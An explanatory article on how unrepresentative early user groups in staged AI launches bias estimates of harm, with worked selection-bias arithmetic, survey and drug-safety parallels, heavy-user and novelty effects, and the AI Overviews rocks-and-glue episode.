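# Unrepresentative early cohorts in staged AI launches

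## Staged launches and who gets access first

A staged launch opens a product to successively larger or different groups of people or places instead of to everyone at once. Software companies have worked this way for years. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), a paper on how to schedule such launches, uses the industry terms "phased release" and "staged rollout" and cites Apple's App Store, where an update can reach users over seven days on a fixed timetable. Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) systems launch chatbots and driverless cars in a similar way, but their stages often last weeks or months, and someone usually chooses who gets access first.

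A staged launch can expand the model's capability or its audience from one stage to the next. OpenAI expanded capability when it released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months, each free for anyone to download. Developers today more often keep the model roughly the same and widen the audience. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises an influential account by the researcher Irene Solaiman, who places release on a gradient. At one end the developer keeps the system to itself. Further along come staged release, then access over the internet to a model that stays on the developer's computers, and finally files that anyone can download and run. With each step, the developer gives up some control in return for openness.

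A staged launch usually ends at general availability, when anyone in a market may use the product without an invitation, waitlist or special contract. The people and places that have the product before then make up its early cohort.

### The usual first groups

Eight kinds of early cohort come up repeatedly, and developers have an understandable reason for each.

| First group | Why a developer starts there | Who or what is missing |
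|---|---|---|
| Employees | The developer can watch them, question them and switch the system off the same day | People with no inside knowledge and no loyalty to the company |
| Trusted testers, whom the developer selects and invites, often under a confidentiality agreement | They bring expertise and keep faults private | Ordinary use at ordinary volume |
| Opt-in testers, members of the public who asked to try an unfinished product | Goodwill: they expect faults and tend to forgive them | Everyone who never asked for it |
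| Subscribers | They bring revenue, and the price keeps numbers down | People who cannot or will not pay |
| Software developers who build on the system | They understand its limits, and the company can revoke their access | People who meet the system only inside a finished app |
| Companies | They bring revenue, sign contracts and supervise their staff | Private use, late at night or by children |
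| One city | The operator can choose easy streets and mild weather, and keep its support staff close | Snow, unfamiliar road layouts, other driving habits |
| One country | Regulation may be light, and a failure there may attract less notice | Other languages, laws and customs |

Real launches mix these approaches. For instance, robotaxi companies began with invited riders in quiet suburbs, and Microsoft tried its Bing chatbot in India before offering it more widely. Employees often get access before anyone else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review, observes that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first.

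Ease of withdrawal matters to nearly every choice in the table. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues ways to manage the risks of general-purpose AI, including a gradual release that begins with a "small and selected deployer base" (deployers are the organisations that put a model to use). Those first deployers reach the model through a hosted interface, so the developer can update or shut down every copy if something goes wrong, which it can no longer do after publishing the model's files. Gipiškis and colleagues deliberately describe each measure without saying when to use it, so the entry is a record of a known practice, not a recommendation for every launch.

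The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, one of the *AI Act Documents*, goes a little further. Companies that sign it promise appropriate safety measures. The code's examples of these measures include giving vetted users access first and then "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring".

Sometimes the developer does not freely choose who gets access first. In June 2026, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to, and it shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and cyber defenders. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* that the three variants included both the company's most powerful model and its most affordable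 one. A small group of vetted partners is a plausible first audience for the most powerful model, but it is much less representative of the people who would eventually use the most affordable one.

In each of these cases, the developer chose where to start for commercial, legal or safety reasons rather than to draw a sample, and the makeup of the cohort followed from those reasons.

### Two jobs for one stage

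Developers use an early stage to limit harm while little is known about the system and to gather evidence about what will happen in the next stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes both purposes, saying that staged deployment lets developers widen access gradually while they monitor unexpected uses and study potential harms. In one common kind of launch, the two purposes work well together.

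*Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (Mao and Bojinov, 2021) describes how the professional network LinkedIn releases a new feature. In the risk mitigation stage, LinkedIn gives the feature to a small share of users, with standard settings of 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%, so that engineers can look for faults while few people are affected. In the effect estimation stage, the share rises to 50%, because an even split between users with and without the feature gives the most precise measure of its effect. At every stage, LinkedIn chooses at random which users get the feature.

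The random draw matters because it can put the users a change harms into the first group. In one of their examples, a LinkedIn team tried a new way of bidding automatically for advertising space. In the first round, adverts reached more people and got more clicks overall. Further analysis showed that campaigns aimed at small audiences were spending less of their budgets, which cut LinkedIn's revenue from them. The team traced the problem to a single setting that governed every campaign, made it adapt to each one, and launched the corrected version. They could find the fault because the first group included small-audience campaigns. If LinkedIn had started with its broadest campaigns, the early figures would have looked just as good and the loss would have surfaced later.

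Mao and Bojinov also used seven months of such experiments to estimate the value of the early rounds. They compared each feature's measured effect in an early round with its effect in the later one, after engineers had improved it, and found an additional 20% improvement in one of LinkedIn's primary metrics. The comparison makes sense only because both rounds drew on the same population. If the first group had been hand-picked, the difference would reflect both the better product and the change of users, and the two measured effects alone could not separate them.

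Most AI launches lack this property, because their developers limit harm by admitting people who are less likely to come to harm, as well as by admitting fewer people. *Balancing Risk and Reward* considers only the number of people admitted. The company decides in advance how much total loss it will tolerate, and at each stage an algorithm sets the share of new users who get the product so that the chance of exceeding that limit stays small. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% cuts the expected harm about tenfold without changing the mix of people, so the company gets less evidence, but the evidence is not biased.

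Choosing safer people first makes the early cohort less representative. A scoring sheet in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) shows how ordinary this choice is. A language model uses the sheet to grade four-phase plans for introducing a change across an organisation. Of the 60 points for the quality of the phasing, 35 go to plans that start with low-risk groups, such as test accounts and the IT department, and leave critical or complex environments until later. A plan that puts a high-impact group in the first phase without justification loses 35 points.

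Leaving the groups most likely to run into trouble until the end is a sensible way to contain damage, but it is close to the worst design for learning what will happen in phase four. A plan with full marks could pass through its first phases without incident while the organisation learned almost nothing about the departments it was worried about.

Developers can have good reasons not to draw their first users at random. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch. One per cent of them is a million people, including children and people in serious distress, and for a severe enough harm a million is too many to start with. A new product may have no list of users to draw from. A robotaxi company cannot start on randomly chosen streets across a continent, because it needs permits, maps and somewhere to charge its cars. Selecting the first users often limits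 early harm better than a random draw could, but it is a mistake to treat the resulting record as evidence of how the product will perform in wider use.

### Few harms in stage one, so few in stage two

Suppose a town builds a swimming pool and lets only the local swimming club use it in May. Nobody needs rescuing. The manager then proposes to open the pool to everyone in June with the same two lifeguards, citing the record for May.

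The club swimmers are the early cohort. The target population is the people and conditions the pool will have in the next stage, here toddlers, weak swimmers and crowded Saturdays. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The manager would be making one by writing down the argument and evidence that the pool is acceptably safe for public swimming with two lifeguards. The manager infers from the few harms in stage one that there will be few in stage two, and the same inference is at issue in every staged launch.

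A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as places, weather, speeds and hours, for which engineers designed its driving system. A rough equivalent for the pool would be daylight, at most 80 bathers and both lifeguards on duty. A Saturday full of toddlers can meet all of these conditions, so staying within them does not guarantee that the new users resemble the old ones. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a looser version for AI models in general, in which the provider requires deployers to keep to a predefined scope so that nobody uses a model in a setting where it may be unsafe. This restricts where and for what people use the model, but it may do little to restrict who uses it.

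The manager's record for May is accurate, but it applies to June only if the newcomers swim about as well as the club does, conditions stay much the same, and the manager would have heard about any near-drowning in May. With an AI product, the developer may also have changed the system between stages. Mao and Bojinov deal with this by allowing only minor changes, and only before the 50% round, so that the final version always gets a proper test.

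The strength of the inference depends heavily on what the next stage is. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to large technology companies, a bank and over 40 other organisations to give defenders a head start. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company later invited about 150 more. If Anthropic chose these in much the same way as the first organisations, few problems among the first group is reasonable evidence about the second. It would be far weaker evidence about a release to the public, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes as an eventual goal for the successor model Mythos 5. An early record can also make a system look riskier than it will be in public use, because testers who spend their days attacking it may produce far worse results than the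 public ever will.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) described the general problem in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a survey of methods for judging whether generative AI is safe. They warned that staged releases and pilot studies "may not allow for generalisations to novel contexts", especially when a study looks closely at one local setting. They added that small trials can mislead because some effects disappear once everybody adopts a technology. For example, the first few applicants to write their job letters with a chatbot might gain an advantage that vanishes when every applicant has one. Weidinger and colleagues also objected that a pilot realistic enough to be informative has to put the system in front of real people, which exposes them to the risk it is meant to measure. They covered all this in one paragraph and did not work out how far a particular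 safety record might mislead.

Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024) argue in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* that developers who collect user feedback often assume that what one user says and does will generalise to the larger groups that user belongs to. Their examples come from law, education and work, where ChatGPT changed how institutions operated as well as what individuals did. A few students with early access could reveal a good deal about the chatbot's mistakes, but even if they were chosen at random, they could not show what happens to a university's marking when most of the class is using it.

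## How an unrepresentative cohort distorts an estimate of harm

Suppose a chatbot will eventually have two groups of users. Low-risk users will make up 96% and suffer one serious harm per 100,000 user-months (a user-month is one person using the product for one month). High-risk users, such as people in a mental health crisis, will make up the other 4% and suffer 100 serious harms per 100,000 user-months. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

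Each group is a stratum, a subgroup of users or conditions with its own harm rate, which is the number of harmful events per unit of use. To find the harm rate for everybody, multiply each stratum's share of users by its harm rate and add up the results:

overall harm rate = sum over strata of (share × harm rate)

For the chatbot, this gives 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.96 serious harms per 100,000 user-months. High-risk users are 4% of the population and suffer about 80% of the harm.

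Now suppose the developer starts with adults who sign up using a work email address, and only 0.2% of them are high-risk.

| | Low-risk users | High-risk users | Overall harm rate per 100,000 user-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate per 100,000 user-months | 1 | 100 | |
| Share of the target population | 96% | 4% | 4.96 |
| Share of the early cohort | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.20 |

The chatbot is exactly as dangerous to a high-risk user in the early cohort as it will be to one in the target population. The developer nevertheless measures about a quarter of the harm rate that the public will experience, purely because of who got access. This gap is selection bias, and subtracting one overall rate from the other gives a formula for it:

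selection bias = sum over strata of (early share − target share) × harm rate

The low-risk users contribute (0.998 − 0.96) × 1 = 0.038 to the bias and the high-risk users contribute (0.002 − 0.04) × 100 = −3.8, for a total of about −3.76 per 100,000.

Shares add up to 100%, so a larger share for one stratum means a smaller share for another. With two strata, the bias is therefore the difference between the cohort's and the population's share of one stratum, multiplied by the difference in harm rate between the strata, here −0.038 × 99. If either difference is zero, so is the bias. An early cohort can have far too many programmers or far too few pensioners and still give an accurate estimate, as long as those people come to harm about as often as everyone else.

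The estimate can also be too high. If 10% of the early cohort were high-risk, the developer would measure 10.9 harms per 100,000, more than double the true figure. Selection can work in both directions in medical research too. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of how to investigate possible side effects of drugs, study volunteers may be unusually health-conscious, or they may have advanced disease or have had an earlier treatment fail. A developer who knows only that its testers volunteered therefore can't yet tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

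### A million testers and the wrong answer

Selection bias is easy to confuse with bad luck in a small test. When harms are rare and independent of one another, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number. If 50,000 people from the early cohort use the chatbot for a month, the developer should expect 0.6 serious harms and has about a 55% chance of seeing none. If those 50,000 people matched the target population instead, the developer should expect about 2.5, and the chance of seeing none would fall to 8%.

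Testing more people from the same early cohort does not correct the estimate. With 1,000,000 of them, the developer should expect 12 serious harms, whereas a million representative users would suffer about 50. If the developer sees exactly 12, the 95% confidence interval (the range of rates reasonably consistent with that count) runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 per 100,000, well below the true public rate of 4.96.

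The smaller test was less misleading because its interval was so wide that it would almost always have included 4.96. Adding 950,000 testers narrowed the interval around 1.2, which is the correct figure for the early cohort but not for everyone else. The developer's arithmetic is correct, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a general formula for this problem. For any dataset, however someone collected it, the difference between its average and the population's average is

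error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation

Here f is the fraction of the population in the dataset, and the standard deviation measures how much people differ on the outcome. The correlation is between the outcome and being in the dataset. If people with high values are more likely to be included, the correlation is positive and the average comes out too high. The formula follows from algebra and assumes nothing about how people were selected, but it does assume the recorded values are true.

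A random draw keeps the correlation extremely close to zero, but self-selection does not, and Meng showed that even a small correlation can badly distort an estimate. He guessed that all the recent polls before the 2016 US presidential election might together have covered 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose that Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to answer, so that 0.95% of them responded against 1.05% of everyone else. The correlation would be only −0.005, which is about what Meng estimated from a large election survey, but Trump would appear to be losing a tied race by 47.5% to 52.5%. The usual formula gives 2.3 million responses a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but these would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400, which has a margin of 5 points.

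The same effect applies to the chatbot. If it eventually has 100 million users, the correlation between being one of the million early testers and suffering a serious harm is about −0.0005, a tenth of Meng's figure. Even so, the million testers estimate the public's harm rate only about as accurately as 35,000 users drawn at random, who would suffer fewer than two serious harms in total. Ten million testers with the same mix would still be equivalent to about 35,000 random users, because adding testers doesn't reduce the bias.

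The error in Meng's formula depends on the fraction of the population covered, f, so a dataset that includes nearly everyone can be very accurate despite some selection. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, acknowledges that a 99% sample would have almost no error, but warns against expecting much benefit from lower coverage. Meng calculated that, with a correlation of 0.05, data on half of the 230 million eligible US voters would give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 400. Those running a staged launch usually have to justify the next step while f is still small.

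A developer also cannot find the problem by studying its early data more closely. Meng pointed out that the data include only people who were admitted, so they contain no direct information about how those people differ from people who were not admitted. The developer needs outside information, such as an estimate of how many high-risk users the public release will bring.

### Surveys that overstated vaccination

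Statisticians can rarely check large, unrepresentative datasets against an official count, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose. The study covered 9 January to 19 May 2021 and used figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as its benchmark.

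The largest survey, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook, invited a random sample of Facebook's active users every day and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 in each round. The third, by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, collected only about 1,000 a week, but from a panel that Ipsos had recruited more carefully. By May the Facebook survey overstated vaccination by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau's by 14, while the Axios–Ipsos poll was off by 4.2.

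With 250,000 responses, the Facebook survey had a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points from sampling alone, but its estimate was off by more than 80 times that. Bradley and colleagues calculated that it was only as accurate for estimating national uptake as a random sample of fewer than ten people. Weighting the surveys' answers to match the population on some traits had not removed the errors. Facebook users who chose to fill in a health survey evidently differed from other Americans in ways the weights did not capture.

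Much the same happened in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared the international version of the Facebook survey, which had a median of 25,000 respondents, with a designed survey of 2,700. Both overstated vaccination, the larger one by 37% on average and the smaller by 14%. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59 in Germany and found errors ranging from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high. Most of the surveys overstated vaccination, but seven of the eight earliest understated it. A researcher who had learned the direction of the bias in spring would therefore have corrected the autumn figures the wrong way.

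*Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) replied to an early version of the study by Bradley and colleagues. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the American Facebook survey, thought the criticism went too far. They agreed that their survey overstated vaccination, but said they had built it to detect sudden changes and compare places, and that a constant bias does little damage to either. They calculated that by the summer of 2021, matching the survey's accuracy in ranking the states by vaccination rate would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people, far more than Bradley and colleagues' figure of ten. They also objected that Meng's correlation doesn't account for people giving wrong answers.

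This is a good defence of the survey, and part of it applies to staged launches. If an update doubles the chatbot's harm rate for everyone, the rate in the early cohort will double too, and the developer can detect the change without knowing the true level. But if the update doubles the rate only for high-risk users, from 100 to 200 per 100,000, the public's harm rate would rise from 4.96 to 8.96, an increase of 81%, while the early cohort's would rise from 1.20 to 1.40. A million testers would suffer 14 serious harms in a month instead of 12, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An early cohort will therefore be slow to show changes that mainly affect people it scarcely includes.

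### When nobody has come to harm

Often a developer has no harms to count. In the 1990s, as keyhole surgery spread, some surgeons similarly claimed no deaths or even no complications in their patients. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded them of a formula now known as the rule of three. If none of n patients has suffered an event, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is about 3/n.

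If each person has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that none of n people is harmed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the probability of harm were any higher, a group of n people would all avoid harm less than 5% of the time.

If 50,000 testers experience no serious harm in a month, the rule gives an upper limit of 6 per 100,000. This is just above the chatbot's true rate of 4.96 per 100,000, but only because the test was small. With 100,000 people from the same early cohort, the developer would still have a 30% chance of seeing no serious harm in a month, and the upper limit would then be 3 per 100,000, well below the true rate.

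The rule of three assumes that the n people come from the population in question. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors. The hospital starts putting low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack in ordinary beds, and none of the first 100 has a cardiac arrest. The rule gives an upper limit of 3% on the risk for patients whom the hospital judges to be low-risk. Using that limit to justify moving sicker patients as well would be reckless.

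The limit for the chatbot should be 20 times looser if only high-risk users come to harm. Of the 50,000 early testers, 100 are high-risk. If high-risk users were harmed at a monthly rate of 3,000 per 100,000, those 100 would suffer three harms a month on average, and the test would still record no harms 5% of the time. In the target population, where 4% of users are high-risk, the overall rate would be 120 per 100,000. A test with no recorded harms is therefore compatible with a public harm rate 20 times the 6 per 100,000 that the rule appears to guarantee. The factor of 20 is the ratio of the high-risk shares, 4% to 0.2%. If the early cohort had no high-risk users, the test would put no limit on their harm rate.

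Some statisticians would rather not rely on the upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts usually know something about a risk before they collect data and should express it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, which the data then update. The paper warns that deliberately cautious limits can backfire when used in later calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A developer could follow this advice by starting with separate priors for low-risk and high-risk users, perhaps based on earlier chatbots. At the true rate, 100 high-risk testers would get through a month without serious harm about 90% of the time, so their clean record should barely change the developer's view of that group. But a developer that has never thought about high-risk users will not have a prior for them.

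A representative test can also miss rare failures if it is too small. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to predict such failures. They sent a language model each query many times and estimated the probability of a harmful answer. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, which a single attempt would almost certainly miss. They then took the ten queries with the highest probabilities, fitted a line to show how the highest probabilities rise with the number of queries, and extended it. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten.

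The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that beta-test data can help when the two differ, but not when the distribution changes over time. However, if 0.2% of beta users were high-risk, the test would include few of their queries, and extrapolating a hundredfold would not add the missing ones.

### Harms that go unreported

So far the developer has known about every harm. In practice it learns of only some, and how many depends on the people involved. The reporting rate is the share of harmful events that reach the developer in a form it recognises. It adds a third term to the sum:

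observed harm rate = sum over strata of (early share × harm rate × reporting rate)

Suppose the developer hears about half of the harms to low-risk users and a tenth of the harms to high-risk users, who may be unable to fill in a feedback form. In a month, a million early testers would suffer 12 serious harms and report about five. A million representative users would suffer about 50 and report only nine. Better recruitment corrects the proportions of low-risk and high-risk users in the cohort, but the developer would still miss most of the harms to high-risk users.

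Reporting rates can also change from one stage to the next. Suppose keen early testers report half of all harms, whatever their risk, and the public reports one in 20. After general availability, the developer would receive 0.25 reports per 100,000 user-months, down from 0.6 in the early stage. The product would appear safer even though the actual harm rate had quadrupled.

Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem. Once a medicine is on sale, they can divide the number of reported side effects by an estimate of how many patients took it, usually based on sales or prescriptions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the resulting rate a rough proxy, because doctors and patients leave many side effects unreported, while press coverage or a lawsuit can sharply increase reports even if the drug hasn't changed. *Aspects to consider in causality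 assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating the analysis with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten, to see whether under-reporting could change the conclusion.

Multiplying the number of reported cases to correct for underreporting works only if there are some cases to multiply. A developer with no reports can instead divide the rule of three's upper limit by the reporting rate. If one harm in ten gets reported, 50,000 testers with no reports give an upper limit of 60 per 100,000 rather than 6, before allowing for selection. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries as an example. If 99% of a city's residents answer and all say they have had none, burglary must be rare there, but the same answer from only 10% is much weaker evidence.

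When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. A developer who counts in user-months can easily overlook the length of time. Testing with 50,000 people for one month and with 5,000 people for ten months both total 50,000 user-months, but only the longer test could reveal a harm that takes six months to develop, such as a growing dependence on the chatbot.

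### Different people, different use, a different system

The calculations above held each group's harm rate fixed and changed only the mix of people. Between two stages of a real launch, the harm rates may move as well, because the same people start using the product differently or because the developer has changed it. The full difference between the stages is

change in overall harm rate = sum of (target share − early share) × early harm rate + sum of target share × change in harm rate

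In the chatbot example, opening access to the public raises the overall harm rate from 1.20 to 4.96 per 100,000. Suppose that high-risk users then confide in the chatbot more as the months pass, and their harm rate climbs from 100 to 150 per 100,000, which raises the overall rate to 6.96. The developer then adds a voice mode that high-risk users find especially absorbing, which raises their rate to 200 and the overall rate to 8.96. Of the total increase of 7.76, 3.76 comes from the change in who uses the chatbot, 2 from the change in how they use it, and 2 from the voice mode. Even a perfectly representative early cohort would have removed only the 3.76 from the gap between the early estimate and the final rate.

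People's use of an AI product can change after they sign up, as it did with ChatGPT. In *chatgpt really does offer mundane*, David Deming describes the results of a large study of ChatGPT conversations that he co-authored with researchers at OpenAI. In June 2024, about half of all messages had nothing to do with work. A year later, 73% did not. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, and the longer people had ChatGPT, the more of their messages were personal. New users with different interests therefore don't explain most of the growth, although early adopters did differ from those who came later (for one thing, they were disproportionately male).

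Deming's figures cover topics, not harm, but they suggest that a developer could study a perfectly representative sample of the public for a month and still miss much of what those same people will be doing a year later.

The remedies differ too. To detect a change in use, the developer can keep the same version and follow the same people for longer. To measure the effect of a new version, it can randomly assign the old and new versions to similar users over the same period, much as LinkedIn does with its features. Comparing one stage with the next is not enough, because a new version can change what people do. For instance, multimedia requests made up a growing share of ChatGPT messages over the year, which Deming attributes to the addition of image generation.

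## Opt-in testers and heavy users

To become opt-in testers, people have to hear about the test, find the sign-up page, accept a warning that things may go wrong and perhaps wait weeks for a place. Those who get through this tend to be interested in the technology, good with software and patient when it fails, and many have read about what the product can't do.

These traits affect the evidence differently. Interest changes what people use the product for. Skilled users get fewer bad results because they rephrase vague questions. Patient testers report fewer faults because they tolerate problems that others would complain about. The same concern applies to the fans Tesla invited to ride in its first robotaxis. Knowledge of the product's limits changes what happens after a bad result. For example, someone who knows that chatbots invent references will look one up before citing it.

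Software companies have relied on volunteer testers for decades, often without checking who they are. *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (2018) says that companies often take whatever testers they can get, and mentions a product so closely tailored to one group of testers that its maker could not sell it elsewhere. CRoCS, the Czech security research group behind the study, compared testers and ordinary users of an online security product. It reports that the two groups came from significantly different mixes of countries, which matters for catching faults in translation or local settings.

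Mozilla once asked Firefox users to share data on how well the browser performed, and fewer than 3% agreed. Mozilla could at least check this group for bias, because Firefox already sent it a few basic facts about users, such as their operating system and how long the browser took to restore a session. Most developers know much less about the people who did not volunteer. Mozilla also surveyed the testers of Firefox 4 to find out which kinds of user were missing. Over 30,000 replied, but they were only about 7% of the testers, and they had in effect volunteered twice, first to test the browser and then to answer the survey.

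### Who turns up in a short test

A short test can overrepresent heavy users even when it is open to everyone. In an A/B test, such as LinkedIn's comparisons of users with and without a new feature, people who rarely use the product may not use it before the test ends. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, named the resulting error heavy-user bias.

In their example, a website has 100 users who visit every day and 100 who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test will include about 150 people, and two thirds of them will be heavy users, who are only half of all users. Suppose a new feature would confuse 10% of heavy users and 40% of light users. The company would find that the feature confused 20% of the people in the test, but the true figure for all users is 25%.

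Here a longer test soon solves the problem. Each extra day halves the number of light users who have yet to appear, and after a week fewer than one of the 100 is still missing on average. But many real products have users who visit once a month or once a year. Someone who visits on one day in 100 has only a 13% chance of appearing in a two-week test. Wang and colleagues proved that when a product has many such people, the bias in the measured effect of a new feature shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of the test in days:

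heavy-user bias ≈ true effect × f(0) / k

The term f(0) describes how common extremely light users are, measured as the density of users whose daily chance of visiting is close to zero. Doubling the length of the test only halves the bias.

Knowing how fast the bias shrinks makes it possible to remove most of it, using a standard statistical method called the jackknife. Let h(k) be the estimate from k days, and suppose it equals the true value plus b/k, where b is unknown. Then k × h(k) equals k times the true value plus b, and (k − 1) × h(k − 1) equals k − 1 times the true value plus the same b. Subtracting one from the other cancels b and leaves the true value:

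corrected estimate = k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1)

Wang and colleagues calculate h(k − 1) by leaving out each day of the test in turn and averaging the results, which gives a less erratic estimate than dropping only the last day.

The correction was tried in two simulations of 14-day tests, with 1,000 people in each group and a true feature effect of 1/3. In one simulation the effect stayed constant, and in the other it was stronger when the feature was new to a user. The block bootstrap, another correction that resamples the data, was also tried.

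| Average error in the estimated effect | Constant effect | Stronger effect at first |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Jackknife | −0.002 | 0.013 |
| Block bootstrap | 0.008 | 0.023 |

When the effect was constant, the uncorrected tests overstated it by about 7%, and the jackknife left an error too small to distinguish from zero. When the effect was stronger at first, the jackknife removed about two thirds of the error.

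The proof assumes that users are independent draws from one fixed population, that they don't influence one another, that the feature doesn't change how often they visit, and that each person's habits and response to the feature stay the same. A chatbot that people return to more and more would break these assumptions, as would a product whose mistakes spread on social media.

Heavy-user bias affects averages per person. If the company counted harms per visit, the length of the test would make no difference in this model, because heavy users make two thirds of each day's visits. But light users are half of the people and make only a third of the visits, so a low rate per visit could hide a serious problem among them.

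The jackknife also can't correct for people who would never volunteer. It estimates the effect of users who would have turned up if the test had lasted longer, but these people would not join an opt-in test of any length.

### When the novelty wears off

The simulation with a stronger initial effect represents what experimenters call a novelty effect. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes this as users showing more interest in a feature, or responding to it more strongly, because it is unfamiliar. A short test can therefore misrepresent the feature's long-term effect.

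*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) presents an algorithm that looks for novelty effects by checking whether the measured effect rises or falls steadily from day to day. The algorithm found many such effects, mostly in experiments whose designers had not expected them. Big changes that people explore in the first few days were among the most likely to produce them. Adding a chatbot or an AI-written answer above a page of search results is a big change.

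Novelty could make an early record overstate or understate the harm a system does later. In the first week, people may ask silly questions and try to break the system, which exposes faults that everyday use would seldom trigger. They may also be wary of its answers and check them. If they stop checking after a few months of good results, the system could do more harm even if it makes no more mistakes.

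### AI Overviews: a year of testing, then rocks and glue

AI Overviews are short AI-written answers that Google places above its ordinary search results. Google tested them on volunteers for a year before releasing them in 2024, and within two weeks people were widely sharing the feature's mistakes on social media. Google has since replaced the model several times, but the episode is still a useful case because the company had tested the feature in several ways.

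In May 2023, Google invited people to try AI-generated search answers in Search Labs, where users sign up for experiments (*Supercharging Search with generative AI*). In March 2024, it began showing the answers to some Americans who had not opted in. According to Schwartz, in *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface*, Google wanted to learn how "a more general population" would find them. The trial reached a broader group of users, but Google still selected the queries, showing answers for a small share of searches and only when it had high confidence in their quality.

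The American release began on 14 May. In *Generative AI in Search*, Reid (2024) said that people had already used the feature "billions of times" in Search Labs and were more satisfied with their results. Hundreds of millions of people would have access that week.

The most famous mistakes were an answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" that relied on a satirical article, and a suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google soon published an account of what had gone wrong. Before the launch, it had red-teamed the feature (deliberately tried to make it fail) and tested it on samples of typical queries and a proportion of live searches. It said that "practically no one" had asked the rocks question before screenshots of the answer spread. Few serious web pages discuss eating rocks, and the satirical article had appeared on the website of a geological software company. The glue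 suggestion came from a discussion forum. Google also noticed nonsensical new searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and many faked screenshots.

Opt-in selection can't explain much of the rocks episode. Suppose the public asked the rocks question once in every 10 billion searches. A perfectly representative test of 3 billion searches would include it 0.3 times on average and would have a 74% chance of missing it. Publicity later gave people a reason to type it and to look for other questions that would produce equally silly answers. Recruiting more typical searchers in 2023 would not have reproduced that behavior.

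The answer recommending glue on pizza is harder to attribute to publicity, because cheese sliding off a pizza is an ordinary kitchen problem. The system presented a forum joke as advice, and nobody needed to trick it. But there is little reason to think Search Labs volunteers ask about pizza less often than other people. More likely, the fault was rare, or testers saw similar faults and Google did not treat them as a sign of a wider problem. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*, published as the release began, mentions a recent answer that advised drinking urine to pass a kidney stone. Google had removed it within 24 hours.

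A developer can't list every odd question in advance but can estimate how often users will encounter faults that testing missed. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) does this by counting the faults that only one tester reported. If 1,000 reports include 20 such faults, the next user has roughly a 2% chance of encountering a new one. The method treats each report as a draw from the population of users, so reports from Search Labs would describe the next volunteer better than the next member of the public. The paper recommends recording faults automatically, so that the estimate doesn't depend on who reports them. Automatic recording works well for crashes but less well for bad answers, such as a recommendation to use glue, because they don't make the software crash.

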